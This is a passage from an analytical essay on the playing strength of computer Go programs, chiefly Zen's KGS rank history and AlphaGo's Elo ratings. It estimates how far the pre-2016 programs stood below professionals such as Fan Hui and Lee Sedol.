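| April–May 2009 | 2 dan | Zen19 | – | – | more than 20 rated games in a row |
| 10 August 2010 | 3 dan | Zen19 | fast | – | at least 20 games |
| by 1 June 2011 | 5 dan | Zen19D | 15 seconds a move | 26 | held consistently |
| January 2012 | 5 dan | Zen19S | 20 minutes, then 30 seconds a move | – | date given by a forum member |
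| March 2012 | 6 dan | Zen19D | 15 seconds a move | about 26 | won 62% of 58 rated games |
| 28 January 2016 | 7 dan | Zen19X | – | 24 | mostly handicap games |

The date for Zen's 2 dan rank comes from Sensei's Library, as quoted in *How strong is gnugo?* (Wegrzanowski, 2009), a complaint to GNU Go's developers. GNU Go's home page still listed the program as only one or two stones weaker than the best commercial programs, and gave its usual rank on Go servers as 8 or 9 kyu. If Zen was 2 dan, the gap was nine or ten ranks.

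In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, yoyoma (2010) reported that Zen19 had reached 3 dan. A week later KGS showed it about halfway between 3 and 4 dan. By the following June, Zen19D was holding 5 dan (yoyoma, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*). When yoyoma (2012) announced its rise to 6 dan in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, Zen19D had won only 7 of its 14 rated games at that rank. Two days later it had won 62% of 58 games. The random error in that figure is about six percentage points, or a fifth of a rank, so luck alone is unlikely to have lifted a 5 dan program to 6 dan.

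### Other programs on KGS

Crazy Stone may have reached 5 dan slightly before Zen. Under the name "bonobot", it rose to that rank in 2011, but it stopped playing after a few days and its rank drifted back to 4 dan, as KGS ranks can do without new games. Crazy Stone usually entered the server's tournaments without a rank, so its rating record is much sparser than Zen's.

Other programs were two or three ranks below Zen's best account. In April 2009 Fuego was 2 kyu on a 16-core machine, while Zen was 1 dan on four cores. In a list of entrants that KGS published early in 2011, Zen19, Pachi and Aya were all 3 dan, Many Faces of Go was 2 dan and MoGo was 2 kyu. According to Wedd's report on the *Seventy-first KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2011), Aya used six cores, Many Faces of Go used twelve, and MoGo used an ordinary desktop processor. MoGo had needed a supercomputer to beat Myungwan Kim in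 2008.

A rank in these lists can be badly wrong. In another KGS list, Pachi is 2 kyu, Aya 1 kyu, Many Faces of Go 1 dan and SimpleBot 2 dan. SimpleBot's rank must be an error, because it was a very weak program that had been 30 kyu in 2005. Grace left one "improbable data point" out of a chart of these ranks, possibly SimpleBot's.

Accounts running the same program could also have different ranks. The GNU Go account that Mef studied was 11 kyu, two or three ranks weaker than the rank listed on GNU Go's home page. Versions, hardware and operators all varied, so a KGS rank applies to an account under particular conditions.

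### One dan a year

To measure Zen's progress, Grace averaged Zen19's rank at the tournaments it entered each month and added some archived ratings from the server. Zen improved by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013. The Sensei's Library list, which covers several programs, shows about the same rate. This agreement supports Grace's way of extracting the data, but both datasets use KGS ranks and would share any bias in them.

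The dates when Zen first reached each rank show that its progress was uneven. It went from 2 dan in spring 2009 to 6 dan in March 2012, or about 1.4 ranks a year. It reached no new rank in the rest of 2012 or in 2013, which lowers the average from 2009 to the end of 2013 to 0.9. In February 2012 *Computers are very good at the game of Go* listed Zen19 at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, a gain of 1.3 ranks a year. One dan a year is therefore a fair average, but it combines a fast rise with the beginning of a long pause.

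The dates when programs first reached each rank also make progress look somewhat faster than it was. They come from whichever account was doing best at the time, so the record passed from a program on a four-core machine in 2009 to one on a cluster in 2011. Grace warned that hardware varied and that teams tended to use more powerful machines for important competitions.

### The stall from 2012 to 2016

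Zen became the first program to reach 7 dan on KGS on 28 January 2016, almost four years after it reached 6 dan. If it had gained one dan a year, it would have been close to 10 dan by then, above the top of the server's scale. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui on 27 January. According to yoyoma, Zen's promotion would have been the biggest news in computer Go for four years if it had come two days earlier.

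Most of the leading programs' accounts were no stronger than those of 2012. Darkforest settled at 5 dan, level with Zen and Crazy Stone. In January 2016 yoyoma guessed that the versions of those two programs tested by DeepMind were also about 5 dan. The best programs also still received four-stone handicaps against 9p opponents in 2015, as Zen had in 2012.

Each rank in the upper dan levels of the KGS scale spans about 230 Elo points. The step from 6 to 7 dan is therefore no larger than the step from 4 to 5 dan, so the scale does not explain the stall.

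Zen rose from 1 dan on four cores in 2009 to 6 dan on about 26 cores in 2012, partly because of the added hardware. Experiments with fixed programs suggest that each doubling of cores adds 0.4 of a rank, so these 2.7 doublings account for about 1.1 of the five ranks gained. The other 3.9 ranks, or 1.3 a year, came from better software and faster individual cores. After 2012 Zen gained only one more rank, or about a quarter of a rank a year. None of that gain came from extra cores, because Zen19X had only 24 when it reached 7 dan. Software progress must therefore have slowed sharply, though the exact rates are uncertain.

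Another possible cause is that a program could earn a new rank only when its developers put their best version online. Zen19D, for example, went offline in March 2012, apparently so Kato could prepare its computers for the match against Takemiya. Developers may also have had stronger versions that played few rated games on KGS. Still, Zen and Crazy Stone entered enough public events in those years that a large hidden improvement is unlikely.

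### Fast and slow games

The accounts that first reached 5 and 6 dan played very fast games. Zen19D gave each player nine periods of 15 seconds and no other thinking time, and a player used up a period only by taking longer than 15 seconds over a move. yoyoma estimated that programs were typically about one stone weaker in games that gave each player 30 minutes followed by five periods of 30 seconds. Kato's own estimate for Zen19D in 2011 was 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones.

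The table compares fast and slow versions of the same program.

| Date | Program | Fast games | Slower games | Difference in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Zen | between 3 and 4 dan | between 1 kyu and 1 dan | about 3 |
| August 2010 | Many Faces of Go | 1 dan | slightly lower | about ½ |
| June 2011 | Zen | 5 dan | 4 dan (Kato's estimate) | 1 |
| March 2012 | Zen | 6 dan | 5 dan | 1 |

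In the last row, the slower account, Zen19N, also had weaker hardware, so the time limit alone accounted for less than a full rank. The unusually large difference in 2010 came early in Zen19N's record, when the account was still moving between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Zen19S reached 5 dan in January 2012, seven months after Zen19D. That delay is consistent with fast play raising the rating by one rank or a little less and Zen improving by about 1.4 ranks a year.

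Fast games favored programs because short time limits weakened people more. A member's KGS rank came from games at all speeds, and many members played well below that rank when they had only seconds to find a move. Programs also get stronger with more time, because they can run more playouts. Under Zen19S's limits, each side had up to 2.6 times as long per move as under Zen19D's, assuming 125 moves each. At the usual rate, that extra time is worth about half a rank to a program. If Zen still dropped by one rank in slow games, its human opponents must have gained about one and a half ranks.

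Human players may also benefit from choosing which moves to spend their time on. One account running Many Faces of Go had to move every ten seconds, and another had 30 minutes for the whole game, or about 14 seconds a move. The ten-second account had the higher rank, although the average time per move was similar. Mike Novack, another member of the forum, suggested that people sometimes need a long time to read out one position and can save that time on easier moves, which a limit of ten seconds per move prevents.

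In August 2017, *DGS now has full fleet of robot* (2017) listed the ranks of programs on the Dragon Go Server, where players can take days over each move. Pachi was 1 dan, a rank or two below the 2 or 3 dan it had held on KGS. Fuego was 1 kyu, a rank above its 2 kyu of 2009. The two servers have separate scales, and the versions and hardware probably differed, so this comparison neither confirms nor rules out a loss of one rank in slow games.

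### The computers behind the accounts

In June 2011, Zen19D ran on a cluster of six PCs, one with six cores and five with four cores each. Kato later replaced some of the PCs with faster machines. The totals below are calculated from the published parts lists, and the last column shows the number of cores multiplied by their clock speed.

| Date | Use | PCs | Cores | Cores × GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
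| June 2011 | Zen19D at 5 dan | 6 | 26 | 86 |
| March 2012 | match against Takemiya | 4 | 26 | 102 |
| November 2012 | Zen19D | 4 | 28 | 116 |
| January 2016 | Zen19X at 7 dan | 1 | 24 | 74 |

*Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (American Go E-Journal, 2012) lists the parts for March 2012. They add up to 26 cores, although another account of the match gives 22. *Deep Zen vs. Three Japanese Pros in 9X9* (2012) has the November list. From June 2011 to March 2012 the total rose by about a fifth, enough for only a tenth of a rank. Better hardware therefore contributed little to the rise from 5 to 6 dan, unless the newer PCs also lost less time exchanging results over the network. The single server used in 2016 had the lowest total, but it lost no time this way and its newer processors did more work per cycle.

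Moving from a 26-core cluster to a four-core home computer removes 2.7 doublings, or about 1.1 ranks, so someone who bought Zen in 2012 could expect it to play at roughly 5 dan in fast games. Zen19N had weaker hardware and played slower games, but it was still 5 dan that March. Subtracting a full rank for each disadvantage would have put it at 4 dan, so at least one of these corrections is probably too large.

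Pachi's hardware is harder to determine. Its account was operated by Jean-loup Gailly, who had beaten HandTalk in the 1990s while giving it huge handicaps. At the *Sixty-seventh KGS Computer Go Tournament*, Pachi ran on 64 machines, using one core on each for the first three rounds and all 20 on each from the fourth round, for a total of 1,280 cores. It had 32 machines at the *Second 2011 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament*. It was supposed to have 64 again at the *Third 2011 Slow KGS Computer Go Tournament*, but Gailly later learned that some had stopped working.

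Zen's slow account, Zen19S, also changed machines. In the second slow tournament of 2011, it played nine rounds on a six-core computer and the other eleven on a cluster of six PCs. The server cannot separate games played on different hardware, so if an operator makes such changes in rated games, the account's rank is an average of the different versions' strengths, weighted towards recent games. Clusters therefore make KGS ranks overestimate what the software could do on an ordinary computer, but not what the best available system could do.

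### Casual and experienced opponents

Members of KGS often played programs for fun. In 2011 yoyoma thought John Tromp would treat a bet for money "much more seriously than the typical opponent on KGS". In a game described in a discussion of a later account, *Zen19K 8d*, a strong player called cloudnotes took two handicap stones from Zen, then gave back about half the handicap by opening with two poor moves near the corners. Zen won, and the server counted the game like any other, so games like this push a program's rank up.

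Repeated play lowers a program's rating, because members who learn its weaknesses start to win. A commenter in *Pros making progress against AI* (2017) said it was well known that people get stronger against a program they play often, and added that many such accounts were overrated on KGS.

In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010), John Fairbairn predicted that the ranks of Zen and MoGo would drop a long way once people could buy them and learn their weaknesses. He compared Zen with a chess computer he had once bought, which gave him good games until he discovered its quirks and could beat it every time. He thought the computer had in effect fallen from 1 dan to 6 kyu in Go terms.

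Zen rose three more ranks on KGS in the 19 months after Fairbairn's post, while members could play it regularly. Its developers were improving it throughout, so people may still have learned to beat each version, but any such learning was too slow or too rare among KGS members to cancel Zen's gains. A person who studied one program for months might have done much better than the average member.

Tromp's second match suggests how much the remaining advantages were worth. Zen's 3–1 win in January 2012 implied about 3 dan on the European scale, yet Zen19S reached 5 dan on KGS that month. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* at first maintained that Zen19S was stronger than almost all European tournament players, but later accepted that a KGS 5 dan might be only a European 3 dan, because KGS dan ranks were weaker than European ones. The British Go Association puts the difference between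 the scales at much less than two ranks. The rest of the two-rank gap could come from Tromp's greater effort, the longer time limit or luck.

### Handicap games and the scarcity of 7 dans

Zen19X's promotion to 7 dan depended heavily on handicap games. Uberdude, a commenter in yoyoma's 2012 thread, looked at its results the next day and found that the vast majority came from games against low dan players with moderate handicaps. It had played only one even game against a 7 dan, which it won by killing a large group in the centre.

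The rank is therefore only as accurate as the assumed value of the stones. If a program gives a 2 dan five stones and wins half the games, KGS counts the five stones as five ranks and rates the program 7 dan. By Wedd's rule, five stones are worth only four and a half ranks, which would make the program 6½ dan. A program that mostly gives handicaps could gain up to half a rank from this difference.

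Handicap games also put the program at a disadvantage, because it started behind. The programs of this period played badly when behind because they tried to maximise their chance of winning, whatever the margin. As Ingo Althöfer explained in the 2010 thread, for such a program a loss by half a point is no better than a loss by 100. Many Faces of Go often began playing desperate moves once its estimated chance of winning fell to about 40%. These might work against a weak enough opponent, but otherwise they would lower its rank. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the data do not show which was larger.

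Zen19X had few chances to play opponents of its own level. At 7 dan it was 45th on the server's list of its top 100 players, and Zen19 was 95th. Few of the other players on the list were online at any one time, and when Zen offered a game, weaker members were more likely to be the first to accept.

Better evidence came by 31 January, when Zen19X had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans. One of the 8 dans was Pavol Lisý, a European 1p. Zen played stronger players without komi, so the Lisý game was not even. Uberdude's list gives only wins. A week later Zen, on the same type of server, beat Atsushi Ida 8p with a four-stone handicap and 30 minutes each. A program of about 5 dan would be expected to win half of such games, so this result is consistent with 7 dan but does not prove it. Uberdude thought the handicap had been too large for an interesting game.

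### The date of strong amateur level

Programs had reached strong amateur level in fast games by June 2011, when Zen19D held a rank of 5 dan playing at 15 seconds a move. Zen19S reached the same rank in slower games, with 20 minutes each and then 30 seconds a move, in January 2012. The later date is better for comparing programs with people, because ordinary players do not usually measure their strength in such fast games as Zen19D played.

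Even the slower games did not show how well Zen could play against a well-prepared opponent with 90 minutes. If Tromp's match is a fair guide, Zen was still a rank or two short of European 5 dan under those conditions in January 2012. In the serious even games of 2014 and 2015, the best programs performed at about 5 dan. They probably reached strong amateur level against well-prepared opponents between 2012 and 2015, while their KGS ranks hardly changed.

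## How far programs stood below professionals in 2015

The gap between the best programs and professionals was harder to measure than the programs' strength against amateurs, because professionals nearly always gave the programs handicap stones on the full board. Silver and colleagues published a rating list that includes both the leading programs and a professional, Fan Hui. AlphaGo links their ratings because it played the other programs in a tournament and also played Fan Hui.

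### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo was an MCTS program with two deep neural networks added. The policy network suggested moves, and the value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

1. A 13-layer policy network learned to predict the moves of 6 to 9 dan players from about 29 million KGS positions. This took three weeks on 50 graphics processors, and the network reached an accuracy of 57%.
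2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself for a day, while the training made moves from won games more likely. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts a move.
3. The improved copy played out some 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each.

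DeepMind took only one position from each game because neighbouring positions are nearly identical and share the same result. A value network trained on whole human games had memorised the outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. The network trained on self-play had an error of about 0.23 on both.

During a game, the search gave each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. The search therefore tried promising moves first, and a move's bonus shrank with each try. AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The original policy network, trained on human games, worked better in this search than the stronger copy trained through self-play, presumably because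 people consider a wider variety of good moves.

Other programmers noticed the value network most. In *Game Over*, an email thread from the day of the announcement, Coulom (2016) called it the paper's most original idea. Hideki Kato, who worked on Zen, had once imagined such a network but had not thought anyone could train it in practice. On a single machine, AlphaGo's rating was 2890 with all its parts, 2416 without the value network and 2177 without playouts. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1517.

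### DeepMind's tournament

The programs had at most five seconds a move. All except the distributed version of AlphaGo ran on one machine. DeepMind used the latest available version of each program and the best hardware configuration that program supported. The table lists each program's rating and the highest rank it had reached on KGS.

| Player | CPUs | GPUs | Best KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
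| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | – | 3140 |
| Fan Hui 2p | – | – | – | 2908 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | – | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone with four stones | 32 | – | – | 2526 |
| Zen with four stones | 8 | – | – | 2413 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 6 dan | 1929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 6 dan | 1888 |
| Pachi with four stones | 16 | – | – | 1756 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 2 dan | 1298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | – | 1148 |
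| GNU Go | 1 | – | 5 kyu | 431 |

Fan Hui's 2908 was an input. It came from goratings.org, a site that rates professionals, and DeepMind used it to fix the level of the whole scale. On that scale, one KGS dan rank is about 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning. (The paper prints the rating formula with e in place of the usual 10, but that version would give only 64%.)

AlphaGo on one machine won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs, losing only to Zen. Such a one-sided result is a poor measure of the gap. If all the opponents had been a single player, one loss in 495 games would put AlphaGo about 1,080 Elo points ahead, while two losses would put it about 960 ahead. To get closer contests, DeepMind weakened AlphaGo or gave its opponents a handicap. One weakened version, which used no playouts, beat Crazy Stone in 74% of games. The full program gave four stones to Crazy Stone,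 Zen and Pachi and still won 77%, 86% and 99% of those games, respectively.

The stones in these games were worth slightly less than usual. Four stones without komi are worth three and a half ranks, but DeepMind kept the komi at 7.5 points because the value network had been trained with that komi. This reduced the handicap to three free moves, worth three ranks. A 77% score corresponds to 210 Elo points, or 0.9 of a rank at 230 points a rank, which brings the gap to 3.9 ranks. (With ordinary handicap rules it would have been 4.4.) As a check on the ratings, the table compares this calculation with the gap between the even-game ratings.

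| Opponent | AlphaGo's wins, giving four stones | Gap from handicap games | Gap from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 77% | 3.9 ranks | 4.2 ranks |
| Zen | 86% | 4.4 ranks | 4.4 ranks |
| Pachi | 99% | 6.5 ranks | 6.9 ranks |

The two methods agree well, although the Pachi figure is uncertain because one side won almost every game. So AlphaGo on one machine was about four stones stronger than the best earlier programs at five seconds a move. Its lead may have been larger if, like other MCTS programs, it played poorly when behind.

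### The match with Fan Hui

Fan Hui had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. He played AlphaGo behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. Each day he played one formal and one informal game against the distributed version, with no handicap and an impartial referee. In formal games each side had an hour and then three periods of 30 seconds. Informal games had only the three periods. Fan chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

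AlphaGo won the first formal game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation. It won the informal games only 3–2, losing to Fan on the first and last days, even though these games were faster and fast games had usually favoured programs over people. This may be chance, since two losses placed at random among the ten games would both fall among the informal ones two times in nine.

The ten games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui are the only link between Fan and any program in the ratings. DeepMind added all of them to the tournament results, ignoring the difference in time limits. AlphaGo's 8–2 score corresponds to a lead of 241 points, very close to the 232 in the table, but ten games is a small sample. By the method that Silver and colleagues used for their other win rates, the 95% interval for AlphaGo's win rate runs from 48% to 95%, so AlphaGo could have been anywhere from level with Fan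 to about 530 points ahead. This uncertainty alone means that Crazy Stone's deficit to Fan, nominally 979 points, could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,230.

### Lee Sedol's rating

Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo was to play in March 2016, had dominated international Go for a decade. 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo* ranks Lee about third in the world in 2015, still much stronger than Fan Hui. Lee's and Fan's ratings both come from goratings.org, which Rémi Coulom ran and announced on the forum Life in 19x19 (Rémi, 2015). The site's method estimates every player's strength over time from all the recorded games together.

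The first list, in July 2015, rated Lee at 2590. Later lists raised the whole scale by roughly 900 points, and a historical list gives Lee 3506 in August 2014. Ratings can be compared only within one version of the scale, because Lee's original 2590 would wrongly make him weaker than Fan Hui, who had 2908 on the later scale. Early in 2016 pookpooi, in *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, put Lee at about 3500 and Fan at about 3000. Lee was therefore 500 to 600 points ahead, and a 600-point lead would give him a 97% chance of winning a game.

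Among top players, the ratings seem to predict results well. emeraldemon (2015) calculated that Iyama Yuta, rated 104 points above Yamashita Keigo, should beat him 64.5% of the time. Another member found that Iyama had won 61% of all their games and 69% of those since 2012.

Fan Hui's rating was much less certain. The database covered major tournaments well but had few games by weaker players, and Rémi explained that newcomers start from an assumed rating of about 2000. In a thread Rémi started, hyperpape warned against reading much into Western players' ratings. Andy Liu, an American, had reached 175th in the world with one loss followed by four straight wins. A newspaper article quoted in the forum thread *Fan Hui* reported that Fan had climbed from about 600th to 300th in three months, after winning the European professional championship in February 2016. He then lost his next six games,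 though to strong opponents. An error in Fan's rating would shift the ratings of AlphaGo and all the other programs by the same amount, which would change their distance from Lee but not from Fan.

### Three estimates of the gap

Crazy Stone's rating was 979 points below Fan Hui's and 1,577 below Lee Sedol's. At 230 points per rank, these gaps are 4.3 and 6.9 ranks. The gaps for Zen are slightly larger.

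The gap is much smaller when measured by handicap matches. The best programs had beaten 9p opponents with four stones and lost to them with three, which puts the programs between 2.5 and 3.5 ranks below a 9p. University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*, a course page, likewise says that before AlphaGo, top professionals could beat top programs that had three stones.

The third estimate uses KGS ranks. If a program is 6 dan and a 9p equals an amateur 9 dan, as in Wedd's rules on computer-go.info, the gap is three ranks. It would be four ranks at the 5 dan that most leading accounts held, and two at Zen's 7 dan of January 2016.

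By the same rules, Fan Hui's rank of 2p equals an amateur 6⅔ dan, so all three methods can also estimate how far the programs stood below him. The gaps below are calculated from the published ratings, ranks and handicap results, and none of them appears in the DeepMind paper.

| Evidence | Ranks below Fan Hui | Ranks below a 9p or Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Elo scale | 4.3 | 6.9 (Lee) |
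| Handicap matches | 0.2 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 3.5 (9p) |
| KGS rank of 6 dan | 0.7 | 3 (9p) |

Nearly all the difference between the Elo and rank-based estimates is in the gap between the programs and Fan Hui. The gap between Fan and Lee is similar on both measures, at 2.6 ranks on the Elo scale and 2⅓ by Wedd's rules. But the gap between the programs and Fan is six times as large on the Elo scale as it is by KGS ranks. Either the programs' ratings were too far below Fan's, or a nominal 6 dan and a nominal 2p were much further apart than Wedd's rules imply.

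### How games between related programs stretched the scale

Part of the 4.3 ranks comes from AlphaGo's games against weaker versions of itself. The full program beat the version without a value network in 95% of games, and that version won 53% of its games when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones. If Elo ratings worked perfectly, these odds would multiply, and the full program should have won 96% of its games against Crazy Stone at the same handicap, but it won 77%.

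The published ratings are a compromise between such results, and they still predict that AlphaGo would win 89% of those games and 94% of the games against Zen, of which it won 86%. Both predictions are too high by about 155 Elo points, so AlphaGo's rating was probably too far above the other programs' by about that much. Since Fan Hui's rating anchors the scale, correcting the error means raising the other programs' ratings, which reduces Crazy Stone's deficit to Fan from 979 points to about 820.

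The same thing happened on CGOS. In an exchange with Yamashita (2021), *CGOS source on github*, Coulom said he had reconnected a version of Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware as one that had played there three years earlier. Its new rating was about 450 points lower. Coulom suspected that the older Monte Carlo programs had caused the earlier high rating. They beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to the neural-network programs, so the two rating gaps added up to a large one. Without them, the neural-network programs' ratings depended on direct games against GNU Go and could not rise as high. Yamashita thought the absence of Zen might be the reason instead.

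Ratings can also go wrong when two groups of players rarely play each other. Yamashita rated professional players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The strongest woman, Ichiyo Shimizu, had won 65% of 523 games against women and 18% of 163 against men. Her rating was 1578 when Yamashita counted all these games, but 1286 when he counted only those against men. Professionals and programs were two such groups in DeepMind's list, where the only games between them were the ten Fan Hui played.

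In 2017 DeepMind rated its later programs on the same scale. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives ratings of 3144 for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 3739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol and 5185 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. The chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) again has Crazy Stone at about 1900, but this does not confirm the earlier figures, because DeepMind had fixed Crazy Stone, Pachi, GNU Go and the first AlphaGo at their 2016 ratings.

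DeepMind did include the matches against Fan and Lee in the 2017 calculation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a rating gap of 241 points, which would place Lee at about 3500, in line with his professional rating. Including the human matches therefore kept the top of the scale realistic, but it did not correct the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo.

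### Thinking time, hardware and versions

Programs had much more than five seconds a move in serious matches. An hour for 125 moves allows 29 seconds a move, about 2.5 doublings from five seconds, which would make a program like Crazy Stone perhaps a full rank stronger. But AlphaGo also had only five seconds a move in the tournament and far longer against Fan Hui. If extra time had helped every program equally, the gap between Crazy Stone and Fan would be the same at either speed.

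Time therefore affects the gap only to the extent that the older programs gained more from it than AlphaGo did. Coulom put their gain at about 100 Elo points per doubling, while the distributed AlphaGo gained only about 53 for each doubling of hardware. If those rates also apply to time, the short limit exaggerated the gap by about 120 points. Subtracting this from 820 leaves 700, or three ranks at the usual rate. The correction could easily be smaller, since extra playouts had helped programs less against people than against each other.

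Differences in hardware mostly affected Zen. It used eight CPUs in DeepMind's tournament, 24 cores when it reached 7 dan on KGS and 64 cores when it played Franz-Josef Dickhut. Going from eight to 64 takes three doublings, which add about 1.3 ranks. Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs in the tournament, so its rating is a better guide to what the older programs could do. Even so, ChessBase's *alphago vs lee sedol history in the making* describes a four-stone exhibition game in which Crazy Stone had 64 cores, which would add another 0.4 of a rank.

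DeepMind's list gives the highest KGS rank each program ever achieved, and Silver and colleagues warn that the version on KGS may have differed from the one they tested. The list ranks GNU Go at 5 kyu, although its home page gave its usual rank as 8 or 9 kyu. Crazy Stone's 6 dan also looks high. It was 631 points stronger than Pachi, which was 2 dan, so each of the four ranks between them would be worth only 158 points, well below the KGS rate for dan players. If Crazy Stone was 5 dan, each of the three ranks would be worth 210 points.

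### The rising value of a stone

A fixed rate of 230 points is too low for professionals. DeepMind's tournament rated three programs both with and without handicap stones, and there too the value of a stone rose with strength. The handicap, equal to three free moves, raised Pachi's rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. One free move was worth 153 points to Pachi, 175 to Zen and 199 to Crazy Stone. Zen and Crazy Stone were so close in strength that the difference between their figures may be chance, but Pachi's lower figure is consistent with its lower strength.

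For professionals, komi gave an estimate of 302 points a stone. If every stone between Crazy Stone and Lee Sedol were worth that much, the gap of 1,577 points would equal 5.2 ranks instead of 6.9. This is the largest reduction the effect could plausibly cause, and it still leaves the programs two ranks further from Lee than the KGS estimate does. The effect also can't explain the gap below Fan Hui. The stones nearest to Crazy Stone's level were worth less than 230 points each, so a correct conversion there would increase the number of ranks.

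The European rating formula has the same problem. In a discussion with Uberdude in *Revised European go ratings*, gennan, a European 3 dan, used a curve of this kind to convert DeepMind's ratings. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui came out at 7p and the one that beat Lee at 12p, three grades above the highest existing rank. Both figures are believable. But applying the formula on the European Go Database downwards from 7p converts Crazy Stone's rating of 1929 to between 1 and 2 dan. Crazy Stone had taken a game from a 6 dan in 2014 and was evenly matched with Zen, which had beaten a strong 2 dan 3–1 in 2012. The ratings, as well as the conversion, must therefore have placed the older programs too low.

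### A comparison through European players

European tournament ratings can be used to estimate the gap between the programs and Fan Hui without relying on AlphaGo. In their two matches against Dickhut, the programs performed about 0.8 of a rank below him. Dickhut's European rating was 2547 and Fan's was 2759, a difference of 2.1 ranks. The programs were therefore about 2.9 ranks below Fan, almost the same as the three-rank gap on DeepMind's scale after correcting for related programs and thinking time. Both estimates are rough, because the Dickhut matches consisted of only eight games and each of the two corrections could be wrong by half a rank or more.

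This comparison also shows that the KGS ranks gave a gap of only two thirds of a rank because they placed Fan too low and the programs too high. Fan's European rating equals 7.6 dan, nearly a full rank above the 6⅔ dan that Wedd's rules assign to a 2p. The programs had earned 6 dan in fast games on the slightly weaker KGS scale, but their results against Dickhut were worth about 4.7 dan.

Lee Sedol was a further 2.1 to 2.6 ranks above Fan, depending on whether the conversion uses the European formula or 230 points a rank. The leading programs of 2015 were therefore about five to five and a half ranks below Lee. The handicap matches had put them only about three ranks below a 9p, but the professionals in those matches were mostly former champions playing exhibition games, one of them aged 65 according to ChessBase. A program could be three stones weaker than Takemiya or Cho Chikun in an exhibition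 and still be five stones weaker than one of the best players in the world.

In November 2015, DolBaram lost to Lian Xiao with a five-stone handicap and won with six, which puts it between 4.5 and 5.5 ranks below him. Lian was only a 7-dan professional, but in Coulom's first list, from July 2015, he was fifth in the world, 30 points above Lee Sedol.

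## What experts and players estimated before AlphaGo

Programmers and Go players also estimated how strong the programs were and predicted when they would catch up with professionals. The strength estimates help fill gaps in the record of games, particularly before 1990. People later said that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early, a claim that depends on what experts had expected.

### Estimates of past strength

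Very few games from the 1980s show a program's rank. Grace's 2013 study of progress in six fields therefore included two sets of estimates, one from David Fotland and one from the wiki Sensei's Library. Grace plotted both on one chart and headed that section "Educated Guesswork". Fotland warned that early programs had no tournament ratings. His warning applies to both sets, since someone had to guess the programs' ranks from casual games.

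Fotland watched the programs compete for decades, so his estimates of how much they improved may be better than his estimates of their ranks. But he was also judging his own program and its rivals. Sensei's Library can draw on many people's impressions, but its editors may have repeated ranks that programmers had already published. Agreement between the two sets of estimates is therefore only weak evidence that they are right.

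Games against people provide a partial check on Grace's average of one stone a year. Judging by their games, Goliath was about 11½ kyu in 1991 and HandTalk was about 6 kyu in 1997, a gain of 0.9 of a rank a year. Counting back from Goliath at one stone a year gives 24 or 25 kyu in 1978, when Interim.2 beat a 22 kyu player. Progress was much slower after 1997. The next clear advance in the match record on computer-go.info is MoGo's win in 2008, at about 1 kyu, a gain of less than half a rank a year since HandTalk. The long-run average combines those slow years with much faster ones from 2009 to 2012.

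Spectators and opponents were poor judges of a program they had just seen for the first time. Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) reprints an account by Bob Hearn, who watched MoGo beat Myungwan Kim with nine handicap stones. Most of the audience had assumed Kim would crush the program. Kim estimated its strength at 2 or 3 dan, well above the 1 kyu that the handicap implied. The 5 dan moves he noticed may have misled him. A person who finds such moves is usually strong, but MoGo could find them and still chase a hopeless ladder, as it did against Kim the next month.

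Official ranks could also overstate a program's strength. MoGoTW, the later version of MoGo, received an amateur 3 dan certificate in 2010 (reproduced in Lee 2016, a review of matches between people and programs). Early in 2011, MoGo was only 2 kyu on KGS, four ranks lower, when running on an ordinary desktop processor. If each doubling of computing power adds 0.4 of a rank, MoGoTW would have needed a machine about a thousand times as powerful for hardware alone to explain the difference.

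By 2015, people estimating the programs' strength had years of KGS ranks and handicap matches against professionals to use, and their estimates were better. In an April announcement of an event with Zen, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) put Go programs at only about amateur 5 or 6 dan and noted that shogi programs were already level with professionals. The programs' results in even and handicap games give nearly the same range.

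### Predictions with dates

The table lists predictions of when programs would match or beat the best human players. The last column compares each prediction with March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

| Made in | By | Predicted event | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | a computer beats people at Go | 2097 or later | at least 81 years too late |
| about 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer | a program beats Go's grand masters | not in Schaeffer's lifetime | much too late |
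| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | a machine beats the best players | about 2017 | about right |
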